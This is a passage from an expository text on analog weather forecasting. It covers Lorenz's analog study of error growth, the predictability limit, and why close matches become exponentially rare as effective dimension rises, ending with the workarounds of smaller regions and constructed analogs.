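A forecaster would have done worse than Lorenz, because a forecaster needs a match for today's weather, while Lorenz could use the closest pair from anywhere in the five years. Five years of twice-daily maps contain about 3,650 states, so each state appears in only about 220 of the 400,000 pairs on average.

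Lorenz's standard for a match was also lenient. He noted that two analogous states should ideally agree in wind, temperature, water vapor, clouds, sea-surface temperature and snow cover. He compared only the heights of pressure surfaces, which are closely tied to wind and temperature on a large scale.

### From eight days to two and a half

The states in the closest pairs moved apart by nearly 10 percent a day, a rate that doubles a difference in about eight days. More distant pairs separated more slowly. Lorenz could therefore conclude that very small differences double in eight days or less, but he had to extrapolate to distances smaller than any in his data to estimate how much less.

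He based the extrapolation on the form of the equations of the atmosphere. Their most important nonlinear terms are products of two variables, as when the wind carries warm air along and the effect depends on both the wind and the temperature. The simplest such product is $x^2$. If two states have the values $x$ and $x + e$, then

$$(x+e)^2 - x^2 = 2xe + e^2.$$

The difference between the two states thus changes through one term proportional to $e$ and another proportional to $e^2$. Lorenz assumed that the average difference between pairs, written $E$ here, follows a law of the same form:

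$$\frac{dE}{dt} = aE - bE^2.$$

When $E$ is small, the second term hardly matters and the difference grows exponentially at the rate $a$. As $E$ increases, the second term slows the growth, until it stops at $E = a/b$. This is *saturation*, the point at which the two states differ as much as two states drawn at random. If $E$ is measured as a fraction of that random difference, saturation is at 1, so $b$ must equal $a$:

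$$\frac{dE}{dt} = aE(1 - E).$$

At any moment, then, the difference is growing at the fractional rate $a(1-E)$. Let $T_0 = \ln 2 / a$ be the doubling time of a very small difference. A larger difference that kept growing at its present rate would double in

$$T(E) = \frac{T_0}{1 - E}.$$

Lorenz estimated that $T_0$ was about 2.5 days. Putting this and the observed eight days into the formula gives $1 - E = 2.5/8 = 0.31$, or $E = 0.69$. The observed pairs were therefore already 69 percent as far apart as random ones, which fits Lorenz's finding that even the smallest difference was more than half the average. Their distance can never actually double, because it saturates at $E = 1$, so the eight days express only a rate of growth.

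Lorenz obtained $a$ by comparing each difference with the difference a day later. He left out the first day after each match. A difference between two real states is a mixture of patterns, some growing and some dying away, and the two kinds roughly cancel at first. After that, Dockery reports, the points lay close to a straight line:

$$E_{\text{tomorrow}} = 0.78\,E_{\text{today}} + 0.22.$$

Solving the quadratic law for one day ahead gives a curve instead of a line:

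$$E_{\text{tomorrow}} = \frac{E_{\text{today}}}{e^{-a} + (1 - e^{-a})\,E_{\text{today}}}.$$

At saturation this curve has the slope $e^{-a}$. Setting that slope to 0.78 gives $a = 0.25$ per day and a doubling time of 2.8 days, close to Lorenz's best estimate.

The straight line cannot hold for very small differences. It implies that two identical states would differ a day later by 22 percent of the random difference, which is impossible if the atmosphere is deterministic. The line must bend toward zero somewhere below the range of the data, and the quadratic law is an assumption about how it bends. If the fractional growth rate instead fell with the square of the difference, as $a(1 - E^2)$, the same eight-day doubling time at $E = 0.69$ would imply that small differences double in 4.2 days.

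The analogs therefore support only the upper limit of eight days. The figure of 2.5 days also depends on Lorenz's argument from the equations, which is reasonable, but his pairs were too far apart to test it. He considered and rejected the possibility that the closest pairs happened to fall in weather patterns where differences grow unusually fast, which would have made the growth rate misleading.

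### How much time a better match buys

Cecconi and colleagues describe Lorenz's study as the first attempt to estimate a *Lyapunov exponent* from data. This exponent, written $\lambda$, is the rate at which a very small difference grows in a chaotic system, and it corresponds to $a$ in the quadratic law. A difference that starts at $\delta$ becomes $\delta e^{\lambda T}$ after a time $T$. Setting this equal to the largest acceptable error, $\Delta$, and solving for $T$ gives the forecast horizon:

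$$T \approx \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln \frac{\Delta}{\delta}.$$

With a doubling time of 2.5 days, $\lambda = \ln 2 / 2.5 = 0.28$ per day. Suppose a forecast is acceptable until its error reaches half the random difference, and the analog's initial error is 1 percent of the random difference. Then $\Delta/\delta$ is 50, and the horizon is about 14 days.

| Initial difference, as a share of the random difference | Horizon if small differences double in 2.5 days | Horizon if they double in 5 days |
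|---|---|---|
| 8% | 6.6 days | 13.2 days |
| 4% | 9.1 days | 18.2 days |
| 2% | 11.6 days | 23.2 days |
| 1% | 14.1 days | 28.2 days |

Halving the initial difference always adds one doubling time. In the middle column, this is 2.5 days, whether the difference falls from 8 to 4 percent or from 2 to 1 percent. Equal gains in time therefore require reducing the initial difference by the same factor.

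The formula strictly holds only while both $\delta$ and $\Delta$ are small. The last row uses an error of half the random difference, which is not small. The quadratic law, which accounts for slower growth near saturation, gives 16.6 days for that row instead of 14.1. Halving the initial difference still adds 2.5 days.

Lorenz had none of these starting points available. A pair that starts at 69 percent of the random difference already exceeds a tolerance of 50 percent. By the quadratic law, a pair at 50 percent would take about three days to reach 69 percent. To gain those three days, he would have needed 140 years of maps instead of five.

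### A rotating pan of water

If the atmosphere repeats too slowly, a laboratory flow that resembles it might repeat more often. Dockery analyzed the flow in a pan of water on a rotating table. The pan was one meter in radius and ten centimeters deep, heated at the rim and cooled at the center. The rim stands for the tropics and the center for the pole. Under suitable conditions, the water forms a jet around the center with irregular waves on it, much like the flow in the upper atmosphere. One revolution took about two minutes and counts as a "day".

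A camera above the pan photographed floating tracers once per revolution. The first run lasted 1,533 revolutions, but dust and changing conditions left only a short stretch usable. A second run lasted 2,504 revolutions and held the desired flow for more than a thousand of them, but the film advance failed and the photographs overlapped. Dockery got about a hundred velocity maps. Each came from about 160 hand measurements, with an error of roughly 20 percent.

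Unlike the real atmosphere, the pan had no continents or mountains to contend with, so a flow pattern should behave the same way wherever it lies around the pan. Dockery could therefore rotate one map to fit another, which in effect enlarged the library. Rotation improved some average matches to fair, but it also worsened some good matches to fair, and he abandoned it. He suspected that measurement errors had made the calculated angles unreliable. Uneven heating may also have fixed some waves in place, in which case the pan was less symmetrical than he had assumed.

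The unrotated maps gave a wider range of distances than Lorenz's, and the closest pair was at 45 percent of the random difference. Dockery thought this was partly because he had measured only the flow at the surface, while Lorenz had matched three levels. Dockery had too few pairs at the smallest distances to measure how their differences grew. In the closest group he could use, at 65 percent, the differences grew by 11 percent per revolution, enough to double in 6.6 "days". Applying Lorenz's quadratic law to all the usable pairs gave a doubling time of 1.7 "days" for very small differences, with a 95 percent confidence range of 1.2 to 2.8.

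That range includes Lorenz's 2.5 days but excludes the five days that a computer model had given. Dockery concluded that small errors in the atmosphere probably double in two to three days, and that the model had made the influence of small-scale motions too weak. The agreement with Lorenz is weaker support than agreement between independent methods would be, because both estimates use the same law to extrapolate from pairs that were far apart. With the alternative law above, Dockery's 6.6 "days" at 65 percent would imply 3.8 "days" for small differences, more than twice his own estimate.

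### Longer records and artificial pairs

Other meteorologists searched more data. David Gutzler and Jagadish Shukla examined 15 winters in *Analogs in the Wintertime 500 mb Height Field* (1984). They also tried filtering the maps and matching smaller regions, which both reduce the number of independent features that must agree. Kimmo Ruosteenoja used a large set of maps in *Factors affecting the occurrence and lifetime of 500 mb height analogues* (1988) to study when analogs occur and how long they stay similar. But 15 winters is a small fraction of even the 140 years Lorenz had asked for. Huug van den Dool later estimated that finding a truly close match for a whole hemisphere would require a record far longer than anyone could ever collect.

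Lorenz (1982), in *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model*, found a better supply of close pairs in 100 days of daily forecasts from the European Centre for Medium Range Weather Forecasts. The center's seven-day and eight-day forecasts for the same date differ somewhat. They are states of the same model that started a small distance apart, so they can take the place of a natural pair of analogs. How fast they separate sets an upper bound on how good forecasts could become with that model's dynamics, and the skill of the actual forecasts sets a lower bound. The bounds were reasonably close together, and Lorenz concluded that ten-day forecasts could become as good as the seven-day forecasts of the time.

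This method supplies the small initial differences that five years of maps lacked. But those differences grow according to a model, and Lorenz had turned to real analogs to avoid relying on one.

### The two-week limit

*Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* (Shen et al., 2024) traces the two-week limit of weather forecasting to a 1966 report by a panel under Jule Charney, rather than to Lorenz's work of 1969, which meteorologists often credit. In the most realistic model available in 1966, built by Yale Mintz and Akio Arakawa, small errors doubled in five days. The panel extrapolated from this to a limit of about two weeks in winter and somewhat longer in summer.

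In the horizon formula, the forecast horizon depends on how fast errors double. If they double every five days, two weeks is 2.8 doublings, and an error grows about sevenfold. If small errors double every 2.5 days, as Lorenz's analogs suggested, the same growth takes only one week. To keep the two-week horizon, the forecaster would have to start with an error about seven times smaller.

The estimates from that period differ widely.

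| Study | What the researchers compared | Doubling time of small errors |
|---|---|---|
| Charney's panel, 1966 | Runs of the Mintz–Arakawa model | 5 days |
| Charney's panel, 1966 | Runs of Joseph Smagorinsky's model, after the first 30 days | 6 to 7 days |
| Lorenz, 1969 | Pairs of real weather maps, extrapolated | 2.5 days |
| Lorenz, 1969 | A simplified model with many scales of motion | 2 to 3 days |
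| Dockery, 1972 | Pairs of flows in a rotating pan, extrapolated | 1.7 revolutions |

Smagorinsky's model shows that the doubling time of errors depends on the weather as well as on the model. For the first 30 days, its flow was nearly periodic and errors grew slowly. They grew faster only when the flow became irregular, and the panel thought the irregular stage was more like the real atmosphere.

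The fourth row comes from a separate study, *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (Lorenz, 1969), which challenges the rule that every halving of the error adds the same amount of time to the forecast. The rule assumes a single doubling time, but in the atmosphere, errors in the positions of thunderstorms double within minutes, while errors in large storm systems take days. Measuring finer details removes errors that would grow back faster, so each improvement adds less time than the last. If the first improvement added a day and each later one added 63 percent as much as the one before, infinitely many would add only 2.7 days in total, so forecasts would have a limit that better measurements could not remove.

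Researchers still dispute whether this argument establishes a limit. The 63 percent is the factor $2^{-2/3}$, which comes from a formula by the turbulence researcher Douglas Lilly. In *Revisiting Lorenz's and Lilly's Empirical Formulas for Predictability Estimates* (2024), Shen and colleagues argue that Lorenz's own numbers do not show a constant factor, and that the total depends on how one divides the motions into scales. They conclude that neither man's work robustly establishes an upper limit. One referee replied that the physics of turbulence determines the division. The journal's editor pointed to a 2019 study by Zhang and colleagues that also found a limit of two or three weeks. Shen objected that this study relied on a modified logistic equation, the same kind of law that Lorenz used for his analogs, and that the equation's adjustable parameters have no clear physical meaning.

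Lorenz once put the intrinsic range of forecasts at "perhaps three weeks", but added that his assumptions could not be rigorously defended. The range also depends on what one wants to forecast. Ghil and Robertson (2002), in *"Waves" vs. "particles" in the atmosphere's phase space*, summarize his early estimates as a loss of detail after about 10 days and a recurrence of certain broad features of the flow after 10 to 50 days. A forecaster who needs only those broad features can accept a larger error $\Delta$ in the details and has fewer features to match when searching the library.

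## Why close matches become rare as dimension grows

Lorenz's five years of maps held no good analogs, and a record a hundred times as long would have helped little. Two states match only if all their independent features agree at once, and each additional feature divides the chance of a match by roughly the same factor. The length of record a forecaster needs therefore grows exponentially with the number of independent features.

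### From the chance of a match to the size of the library

Suppose that a system's state is a single number that varies evenly over a range of length $L$, and that a past state counts as an analog if it lies in a window of width $\epsilon$ around the target. A randomly chosen past state then has a chance of $\epsilon/L$ of being an analog. If the window covers a tenth of the range, one past state in ten qualifies. If the state consists of two independent numbers, both have to fall in their windows, and only one past state in a hundred qualifies. For $D$ independent numbers the chance is

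$$P \approx \left(\frac{\epsilon}{L}\right)^D.$$

The average wait for a match follows from this chance. In a long library of $M$ states, recorded at equal intervals, about $MP$ states fall in the window. The gaps between one such state and the next add up to the length of the library, so the average gap is $M/(MP) = 1/P$. The Polish mathematician Mark Kac proved this result in 1947, and it is known as *Kac's lemma*:

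$$\langle \tau \rangle = \frac{1}{P} \approx \left(\frac{L}{\epsilon}\right)^D.$$

Here $\langle \tau \rangle$ is the mean *recurrence time*, counted in time steps. The lemma doesn't require successive states to be independent. It requires only that the system be *ergodic*, which means that in the long run it spends the same share of its time in each region wherever it started. To expect even one analog, a forecaster needs a library about as long as the mean recurrence time:

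$$M \sim \left(\frac{L}{\epsilon}\right)^D.$$

The table applies this to a forecaster who gets one independent state every two days, the spacing Platzer and Chapron assumed for the atmosphere.

| $D$ | States needed for a match within 10% of the range | Years of record for that match | States needed for a match within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 5.5 | 8,000 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 550 | 3.2 million |
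| 10 | 10 billion | 55 million | 10 trillion |
| 13 | 10 trillion | 55 billion | 82,000 trillion |

Halving the acceptable distance between a past situation and the present multiplies the size of the library needed by $2^D$, where $D$ is the dimension. That factor is 8 in three dimensions and about 1,000 in ten. *The Role of Data in Model Building and Prediction* (Baldovin, Cecconi and colleagues, 2018) puts the practical limit at about five to seven dimensions.

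A good analog exists in principle. Henri Poincaré proved in 1890 that a mechanical system confined to a bounded set of states will return arbitrarily close to almost any starting state, infinitely many times. Ernst Zermelo used this theorem against Ludwig Boltzmann's account of why gases spread out and never gather again in one corner of a box. Boltzmann replied that the gas would return to the corner, but only after so long that nobody could ever see it happen. Cecconi and colleagues point out that these long recurrence times, which rescued Boltzmann's theory, also make good analogs hard to find in a system with many independent parts.

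In the preprint *Contraction versus Recurrence*, which has not been peer reviewed, Popovich (2026) measured some of these waits in a simulation of Lorenz's three-variable convection model. Each state consisted of five past readings of one variable. The average wait for an analog was 222 time steps within 0.20 standard deviations, 607 within 0.10, and 1,636 within 0.05. Each halving of the distance multiplied the wait by about 2.7, compared with the factor of 4.1 implied by the model's effective dimension of 2.05.

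Frequent sampling may explain part of the gap. If the system passes slowly through the window, several consecutive samples fall inside it, and each counts as a return after one step in Kac's lemma. The time between separate passes then grows only as $(L/\epsilon)^{D-1}$, which implies a factor of 2.1 for this model. Popovich's waits lie between the two predictions. A separate experiment with the same model gave measured exponents of about 1.8 and 2.0 for two samples of target states, which is closer to the theory.

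### Which dimension counts

The $D$ in these formulas is the system's effective dimension, which can be far below the number of variables in the record. A forecaster can estimate it by counting neighbors, because doubling the radius around a state multiplies the number of neighbors by about $2^D$. Lorenz's convection model has three variables, but its states lie on a nearly flat sheet, so doubling the radius gives about four times as many neighbors instead of eight.

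Platzer and colleagues applied a related method to five years of hourly winds over the sea around Brittany. Each map had two wind components at 8,190 grid points, or 16,380 numbers. The effective dimension averaged about 13. As a rough check, they sorted the grid points into regions where the wind behaves alike, and the best number of regions was ten. Although 13 is much smaller than 16,380, the table shows that it is still far too large for close matches.

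Cecconi and colleagues showed that effective dimension can even fall when the number of variables rises. They used a model that Lorenz devised in 1996 as a caricature of the weather around a circle of latitude. Its $N$ variables form a ring, and each changes according to

$$\frac{dX_n}{dt} = X_{n-1}(X_{n+1} - X_{n-2}) - X_n + F.$$

The researchers set the forcing $F$ to 5 and compared two chaotic systems, a ring of 20 variables and a ring of 21. They chose 1,000 target states and counted the analogs of each in simulations of up to ten million states. The share of states within $\epsilon$ of a target fell roughly as $\epsilon^{6.6}$ in the ring of 20 variables and as $\epsilon^{3.1}$ in the ring of 21. The smaller ring's higher effective dimension is peculiar to the chosen settings, since effective dimension usually increases with the number of variables.

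Because the two exponents differ by about 3.5, finding a match within 1 percent of the attractor's size should take about $100^{3.5}$, or ten million, times as many recorded states for the ring with the higher dimension as for the other ring. Hosni and Vulpiani (2017), in *Forecasting in Light of Big Data*, give figures with this ratio, about 100 states for the ring of 21 variables and at least a billion for the ring of 20.

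Cecconi and colleagues also give a figure of 100 states, which is hard to reconcile with their scaling law. The law requires $100^{3.1}$ states, or about 1.6 million, if we ignore a constant that depends on the shape of the attractor. For 100 states to be enough, that constant would have to make analogs about 16,000 times more common than the formula predicts without it. The exponents are therefore a safer guide than the figure of 100.

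Estimating an effective dimension itself takes a lot of data. Cecconi and colleagues cite a rule by Leonard Smith that a reliable estimate needs about $42^D$ states, which is 130 million for a dimension of five. A short record also limits the largest dimension it can reveal. A record of $n$ states contains about $n^2/2$ pairs, and if none of those pairs is close, there is nothing to count. To follow the scaling over a factor of ten in distance, the record needs $n^2$ to be at least about $10^D$. This gives the limit

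$$D \leq 2 \log_{10} n,$$

which Jean-Pierre Eckmann and David Ruelle published in 1992. Ten thousand readings can thus support a dimension of at most eight.

Researchers in the 1980s often overlooked such limits and reported low dimensions for systems that did not have them. Popovich's analysis of 3,330 monthly sunspot counts reproduces the mistake, with an estimated dimension of 2.3. But analog forecasts of the sunspots were hardly more accurate than those of artificial series with the same rhythms and no deterministic rule. For a chaotic laser with an estimated dimension of 2.0, the forecasts were about four times as accurate as for the artificial series. A low estimate alone is therefore weak evidence that analogs will work, and a forecasting test is a useful check.

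### Why dimension matters more than chaos

When a system's equations are unknown, Cecconi and colleagues attribute the failure of analog forecasts to the rarity of close matches rather than to chaos, which often gets the blame. Their clearest example is a chain of oscillators, which can be pictured as ten frictionless pendulums, each swinging at its own rate, with no simple ratio between any two rates. The motion isn't chaotic, so a small difference between two states stays small, and a close analog would give an excellent forecast. But an observer would have to wait about $10^{10}$ steps on average for a moment when every pendulum is within a given tenth of its cycle, which is too long to find one in practice.

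Combining the size of the library with the forecast horizon from the study of error growth shows what each factor does. The nearest analog in a library of $M$ states lies at a distance of about $\epsilon = L M^{-1/D}$. If small differences grow at the rate $\lambda$ and the largest acceptable error is $\Delta$, the horizon is

$$T \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(\frac{\ln M}{D} - \ln\frac{L}{\Delta}\right).$$

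The forecast is useful only if the expression in brackets is positive, which requires $M > (L/\Delta)^D$. This condition does not depend on the growth rate $\lambda$, so a system with a smaller $\lambda$ needs just as large a library before its forecasts are useful. Once the library exceeds that size, a smaller $\lambda$ gives a longer horizon.

With an acceptable error of a quarter of the range, the minimum library is 64 states in three dimensions and about a million in ten. Beyond that minimum, extending the forecast by the time it takes errors to double requires a library $2^D$ times larger in $D$ dimensions. If errors double in 2.5 days, as Lorenz estimated for the atmosphere, extending a forecast by 2.5 days in ten dimensions requires a library about a thousand times larger.

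The conclusion does not apply to forecasters who, like Richardson, calculate from known equations. They do not need a past match, so chaos is again the main limit on their forecasts.

### A library of 10<sup>30</sup> years

The meteorologist Huug van den Dool worked out in 1994 how these odds apply to weather maps. As Platzer and colleagues restate his argument, let $\alpha$ be the chance that two randomly chosen states agree closely enough in one independent coordinate. The chance that they agree in all $N$ coordinates is $\alpha^N$, and the chance that a library of $n$ independent states contains at least one match is

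$$1 - (1 - \alpha^N)^n.$$

Setting this to 95 percent and solving for $n$ gives

$$n \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{\alpha^N} \approx \frac{3}{\alpha^N}.$$

If each of $N$ coordinates agrees one time in ten, independently of the others, a forecaster needs about $3 \times 10^N$ independent states to have a good chance of finding a match on all of them. This is 300 states for two coordinates and 30 billion for ten.

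Van den Dool estimated that matching the flow over a large area such as the Northern Hemisphere to within observational error would take about $10^{30}$ years of data. The American weather agency NOAA cites this figure in *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren’t the Key to Predicting the Current Case*, a post that attributes the difficulty of using analogs to forecast El Niño mainly to a lack of close enough cases. A library of about that length would be needed if a match required agreement on 32 independent coordinates, each with a one-in-ten chance of agreeing, and the record gained one independent state every two days.

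The estimate depends heavily on how close the match must be. If coordinates are normally distributed, two values have a one-in-ten chance of differing by less than about 0.18 standard deviations. Allowing a difference of nearly one standard deviation raises the chance to one in two. Matching ten coordinates then takes about 3,000 states, or 17 years of weather, instead of 30 billion states. Matching thirty coordinates would still take about 18 million years of weather.

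The definition of a "good" analog can be loose. In its *Continuous time analogues*, the French climate laboratory LSCE counts a past map of sea-level pressure as good if its spatial correlation with the target exceeds 0.65 and the typical difference in pressure is below the 30th percentile. A correlation of 0.65 means the two maps share about 42 percent of their variance. The laboratory can measure how often such matches recur because it does not require the maps to agree within instrument error.

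Van den Dool's relation describes the wait for a match to one given state. Finding any close pair, as Lorenz did, is much easier, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of states. With ten coordinates and a one-in-ten chance of matching on each, a library of about 245,000 states has a 95 percent chance of containing a matching pair, while the same chance of matching today's state requires 30 billion states.

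### How far away the nearest neighbor lies

A forecaster usually cannot choose the size of the library and wants to know how good the best available match will be. Platzer and colleagues answered this by deriving the probability distribution of the distances. In a library of $n$ independent states, the $k$-th nearest neighbor lies at a mean distance of

$$\langle r_k \rangle = \frac{\Gamma(k + 1/d)}{\Gamma(k)\, n^{1/d}},$$

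where $d$ is the effective dimension near the target and $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The unit of distance is the *full radius*, at which the ball around the target would contain every state if the power law held that far. The formula behind the earlier discussion of how many neighbors to use, $(k/n)^{1/d}$, is an approximation to this one.

If the 3,650 or so states in Lorenz's library had all been independent, the formula would give the distances below.

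| Effective dimension | Nearest neighbor | 40th neighbor | States needed to bring the nearest to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 710 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 6 billion |
| 30 | 0.75 | 0.86 | $6 \times 10^{29}$ |

Successive maps in fact resemble each other, so the real distances would be larger. In 30 dimensions, the best match out of thousands is three-quarters of the way to the edge. Doubling the library brings the nearest neighbor 21 percent closer in 3 dimensions, 7 percent closer in 10, and only 2 percent closer in 30.

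The formula fit the winds around Brittany fairly well, although the distances to the analogs were about 0.4 to 0.7 times what it predicts when the radius is set to the typical distance between two random maps. With a dimension of 13 and a few thousand independent maps, the nearest analog would therefore be at roughly 0.2 to 0.4 times that typical distance. The researchers also found it hard to tell which of the first few analogs was the best, because they were all about equally far away.

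This bunching of distances occurs in high-dimensional data generally. A squared Euclidean distance is a sum of $D$ terms, one for each coordinate. If the coordinates are independent and similarly distributed, the mean of the sum grows in proportion to $D$, but its standard deviation grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{D}$. For normally distributed coordinates, the standard deviation of the distances is about 22 percent of their mean in 10 dimensions, 7 percent in 100 and 2 percent in 1,000. Nearly all past states are then about equally far from the target.

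Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?*, proved a more general version of this result. Under broad conditions, as the number of dimensions grows, the nearest point in a data set becomes almost as far away as the farthest. A slight measurement error or a change in the weights can then change which state is nearest. The researchers also described exceptions, including data that form tight clusters and data in which a few underlying factors determine all the coordinates. The winds around Brittany are partly an exception of this second kind, because their 16,380 numbers vary as if there were only 13.

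### Some states take much longer to recur

The wait for a match can differ greatly from the mean recurrence time. If matches occur independently at an average rate of one per $\tau$ steps, the chance of finding none in a library of $n$ states is $e^{-n/\tau}$. A library as long as the mean recurrence time therefore has a 37 percent chance of containing no match. Reducing that chance to 5 percent requires a library three times as long, which is where the 3 in Van den Dool's relation comes from. But one wait in twenty is shorter than 5 percent of the mean, so a forecaster with a short record may occasionally find a match.

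The mean recurrence time also differs from state to state, as Catherine Nicolis showed in 1998 in *Atmospheric Analogs and Recurrence Time Statistics*. According to Platzer and colleagues, she found that the variation in recurrence times can be very large compared with their mean, and that some target states need a much larger library than others. They need one because, by Kac's lemma, the system takes longer on average to return to regions it rarely visits. Analogs are therefore scarcest for unusual states, which are often the ones people most want to forecast.

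The local effective dimension also varies. Around Brittany it mostly ranged from 7 to 19, tended to rise by day and fall by night, and varied more in winter than in summer. A forecaster needs 128 independent states to expect one neighbor within half the full radius at a dimension of 7, and about 524,000 at a dimension of 19. Some of this range may reflect the difficulty of estimating the dimension from five years of data, as Platzer and colleagues acknowledge. But even a modest real difference in dimension greatly changes the size of the library needed, so a library with a good average success rate can still lack useful matches for some types of weather.

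### How slowly forecast errors shrink

Statisticians describe the same problem by asking how quickly nearest-neighbor forecasts improve as the library grows. Averaging the successors of $k$ neighbors reduces the chance part of the squared error in proportion to $1/k$. But the $k$ neighbors lie at distances of up to about $(k/n)^{1/d}$, and if the successor changes smoothly with the state, this mismatch adds a squared error proportional to $(k/n)^{2/d}$. The total is

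$$\text{squared error} \approx \frac{A}{k} + B\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{2/d},$$

where $A$ and $B$ are constants. The best $k$ keeps the two terms in balance, which means that $k$ grows as $n^{2/(2+d)}$. The error then shrinks as

$$n^{-2/(2+d)}.$$

This is the error in estimating the average outcome for a given state. A larger library does not reduce any randomness in the outcome itself.

To halve the squared error, a forecaster needs 4 times as much data in two dimensions, 64 times as much in ten and about 65,000 times as much in thirty. No other method can improve on this rate in general if it assumes only that similar states have similar outcomes. Faster improvement requires stronger assumptions about the system, such as those used in local linear regression.

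Redundant variables do not slow the convergence. *k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension* (Samory Kpotufe, 2011) proved that the rate depends on how quickly the number of data points in a ball around the target grows as the ball widens. This growth rate is the local dimension that Platzer and colleagues measured in the winds. A forecaster who records a thousand variables that all follow three underlying ones gets the three-dimensional rate without having to identify those three. Independent noise in the thousand measurements would undo this advantage, because the data would then vary in all thousand dimensions.

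### When a coarse match is enough

A system with a high effective dimension can still be predictable from its past if its large, slow movements have a low effective dimension. Cecconi and colleagues tested this with a second model by Lorenz, in which each of five slow variables is coupled to ten fast ones. The fast variables changed ten times as quickly as the slow ones, and their swings were 20, 50 and 100 times smaller in three versions of the model.

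The researchers searched ten million states for analogs, comparing all the variables without specifying which were slow. At very small distances, the share of analogs fell as $\epsilon^{9.8}$, so the full system had a dimension of about ten. At larger distances it fell only as $\epsilon^{3.1}$, because the fast variables were so small that even a complete mismatch among them added little to the distance, and only the slow variables had to agree. The exponent changed at a distance of about the relative size of the fast variables.

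In the version with the smallest fast variables, a forecaster who accepts a match within 5 percent of the full range can use the lower dimension. The scaling law alone then gives a required library of about 11,000 states, compared with more than five trillion for a dimension of 9.8.

A coarse match should also last longer than the full system's chaos suggests. Tiny differences grow at the rate of the fast variables, but differences in those variables soon reach their maximum size, and the remaining error then grows at the rate of the slow variables. Cecconi and colleagues expect the error in a coarse match to grow about ten times more slowly than a very small error. The forecaster loses the fast details but needs a much smaller library.

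They explain the success of tide tables in the same way. A full description of the water in a harbor would include every small eddy and have an enormous dimension, but analyses of tide records with delay embedding have found an effective dimension of only three to four for the water level. The same analyses put the growth rate of errors at around five per day, so small differences double in little more than three hours. That is far faster than Lorenz's estimate for the weather, but slow enough for a forecast a few hours ahead. The past is a better guide to the tides than to the weather because similar water levels recur so often.

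A low-dimensional description is useful only if it contains what the forecaster wants to know. The slow variables of Lorenz's model do not determine the exact state of the fast ones, and a tide table does not help predict an eddy. The future of the coarse variables must also depend, at least approximately, on those variables alone. Otherwise, unrecorded details will make the forecast inaccurate even when the match is good.

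Cecconi and colleagues think that any method that relies on recurring sequences and assumes nothing about the underlying dynamics inevitably needs exponentially more data as dimension grows. They use this argument to dispute the claim, popular around 2008, that enough data would make scientific theory obsolete. Later work narrows their conclusion somewhat. Baldovin and colleagues describe how other researchers trained neural networks called *reservoir computers* on past states of high-dimensional chaotic systems and predicted those systems well. For very large systems, the researchers used several networks, one for each part of the system.

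Dividing a system in this way helps if each part responds mainly to its immediate surroundings. The library then has to contain a similar *local* situation for each part, but not a similar state of the whole system. If 30 independent features split into ten groups of three that barely affect each other over the forecast interval, a match within 10 percent takes about 1,000 states for each group instead of $10^{30}$ for all of them together. The forecaster can take the ten matches from different dates. But knowing that the groups barely affect each other already requires some theory about the system.

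## How weather and climate forecasters work around the shortage

A close match requires a library of about $M = (L/\epsilon)^D$ states. Forecasters can't wait for a longer weather record, so they either reduce the number of states needed or add simulated states to the library. To reduce the number needed, they lower the effective dimension $D$ by matching less of the atmosphere or weighting only the parts that matter, or they accept a larger distance $\epsilon$ relative to the full range $L$. They can also combine several past states into one match, so no single state has to be close.

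### A smaller region

Weather twelve hours ahead depends mostly on conditions nearby, so in 1989 Huug van den Dool lowered $D$ by matching past maps to the present one only within about 900 km of the place he wanted to forecast. Air moving at 20 meters per second travels 864 km in twelve hours, so that area contains most of what can reach the place in time.

Van den Dool tested the idea on 3,000 winter forecasts of the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface above West Virginia. An analog had to be within about 40 meters of the target to beat persistence at this range, and a 15-year library almost always contained one that close. The average mismatch was 33 meters. A few percent of the matches agreed to within observational error. He later estimated that finding a match that close over a whole hemisphere would require $10^{30}$ years of data.

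The average of the five best analogs had a typical error of 52 meters. Its predicted departures from normal had a correlation of 0.95 with the observed ones, but persistence would also score well on that measure over twelve hours. Predicting the *changes* is a harder test, and there the correlation was 0.77.

A 24-hour forecast needs a circle with four times the area of a 12-hour forecast's, because weather can arrive from twice as far away. If the number of independent features grows in proportion to the area, the required library size is raised to the fourth power, for example from 100 states to 100 million. Van den Dool therefore took two steps of twelve hours. He made separate forecasts for 25 points, each from its own analogs, and joined them into a map about 2,000 km across. He then searched the library for matches to that map. The joined map looked like real weather, and the forecasts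 beat persistence by more in the second step than in the first.

However, persistence forecasts are easy to beat at this range. Yiou and Déandréis write in *Stochastic Ensemble Climate Forecast with an Analogue Model* that meteorologists stopped using analogs for weather forecasting once computer models arrived, because analogs did not perform well enough.

### Constructed analogs

Van den Dool proposed a different remedy in 1994. If no past state resembles the target, a weighted sum of several past states may. Write each state as its departure from the long-run average, let $a_1, \dots, a_K$ be the past states and $s_1, \dots, s_K$ their successors, and choose the weights $\alpha_j$ that minimize

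$$\left\| x - (\alpha_1 a_1 + \dots + \alpha_K a_K) \right\|^2.$$

With the past states as the columns of a matrix $A$, the least-squares solution is

$$\alpha = (A^\top A)^{-1} A^\top x.$$

The forecast applies the same weights to the successors:

$$\hat{x} = \alpha_1 s_1 + \dots + \alpha_K s_K.$$

Suppose the state consists of the temperature anomalies in two parts of an ocean, and we want to forecast next season's rainfall. In one past year the anomalies were (2, 1) and the rainfall that followed was 30 mm above normal. In another they were (1, 2), and the rainfall was 10 mm above normal. This year they are (1, −1). The least-squares formula gives two equations:

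$$5\alpha_1 + 4\alpha_2 = 1, \qquad 4\alpha_1 + 5\alpha_2 = -1.$$

The solution is $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = -1$. Subtracting the second year from the first reproduces this year's anomalies exactly, and the rainfall forecast is $30 - 10 = 20$ mm above normal. Neither year was a usable analog by itself, because they lie at distances of 2.2 and 3.0 from the target, farther than an average year, which lies at 1.4.

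Thirty sufficiently different states can be combined to match any target in 30 dimensions, whereas finding a single state within a tenth of the range of the target in every dimension takes a library of about $10^{30}$ states.

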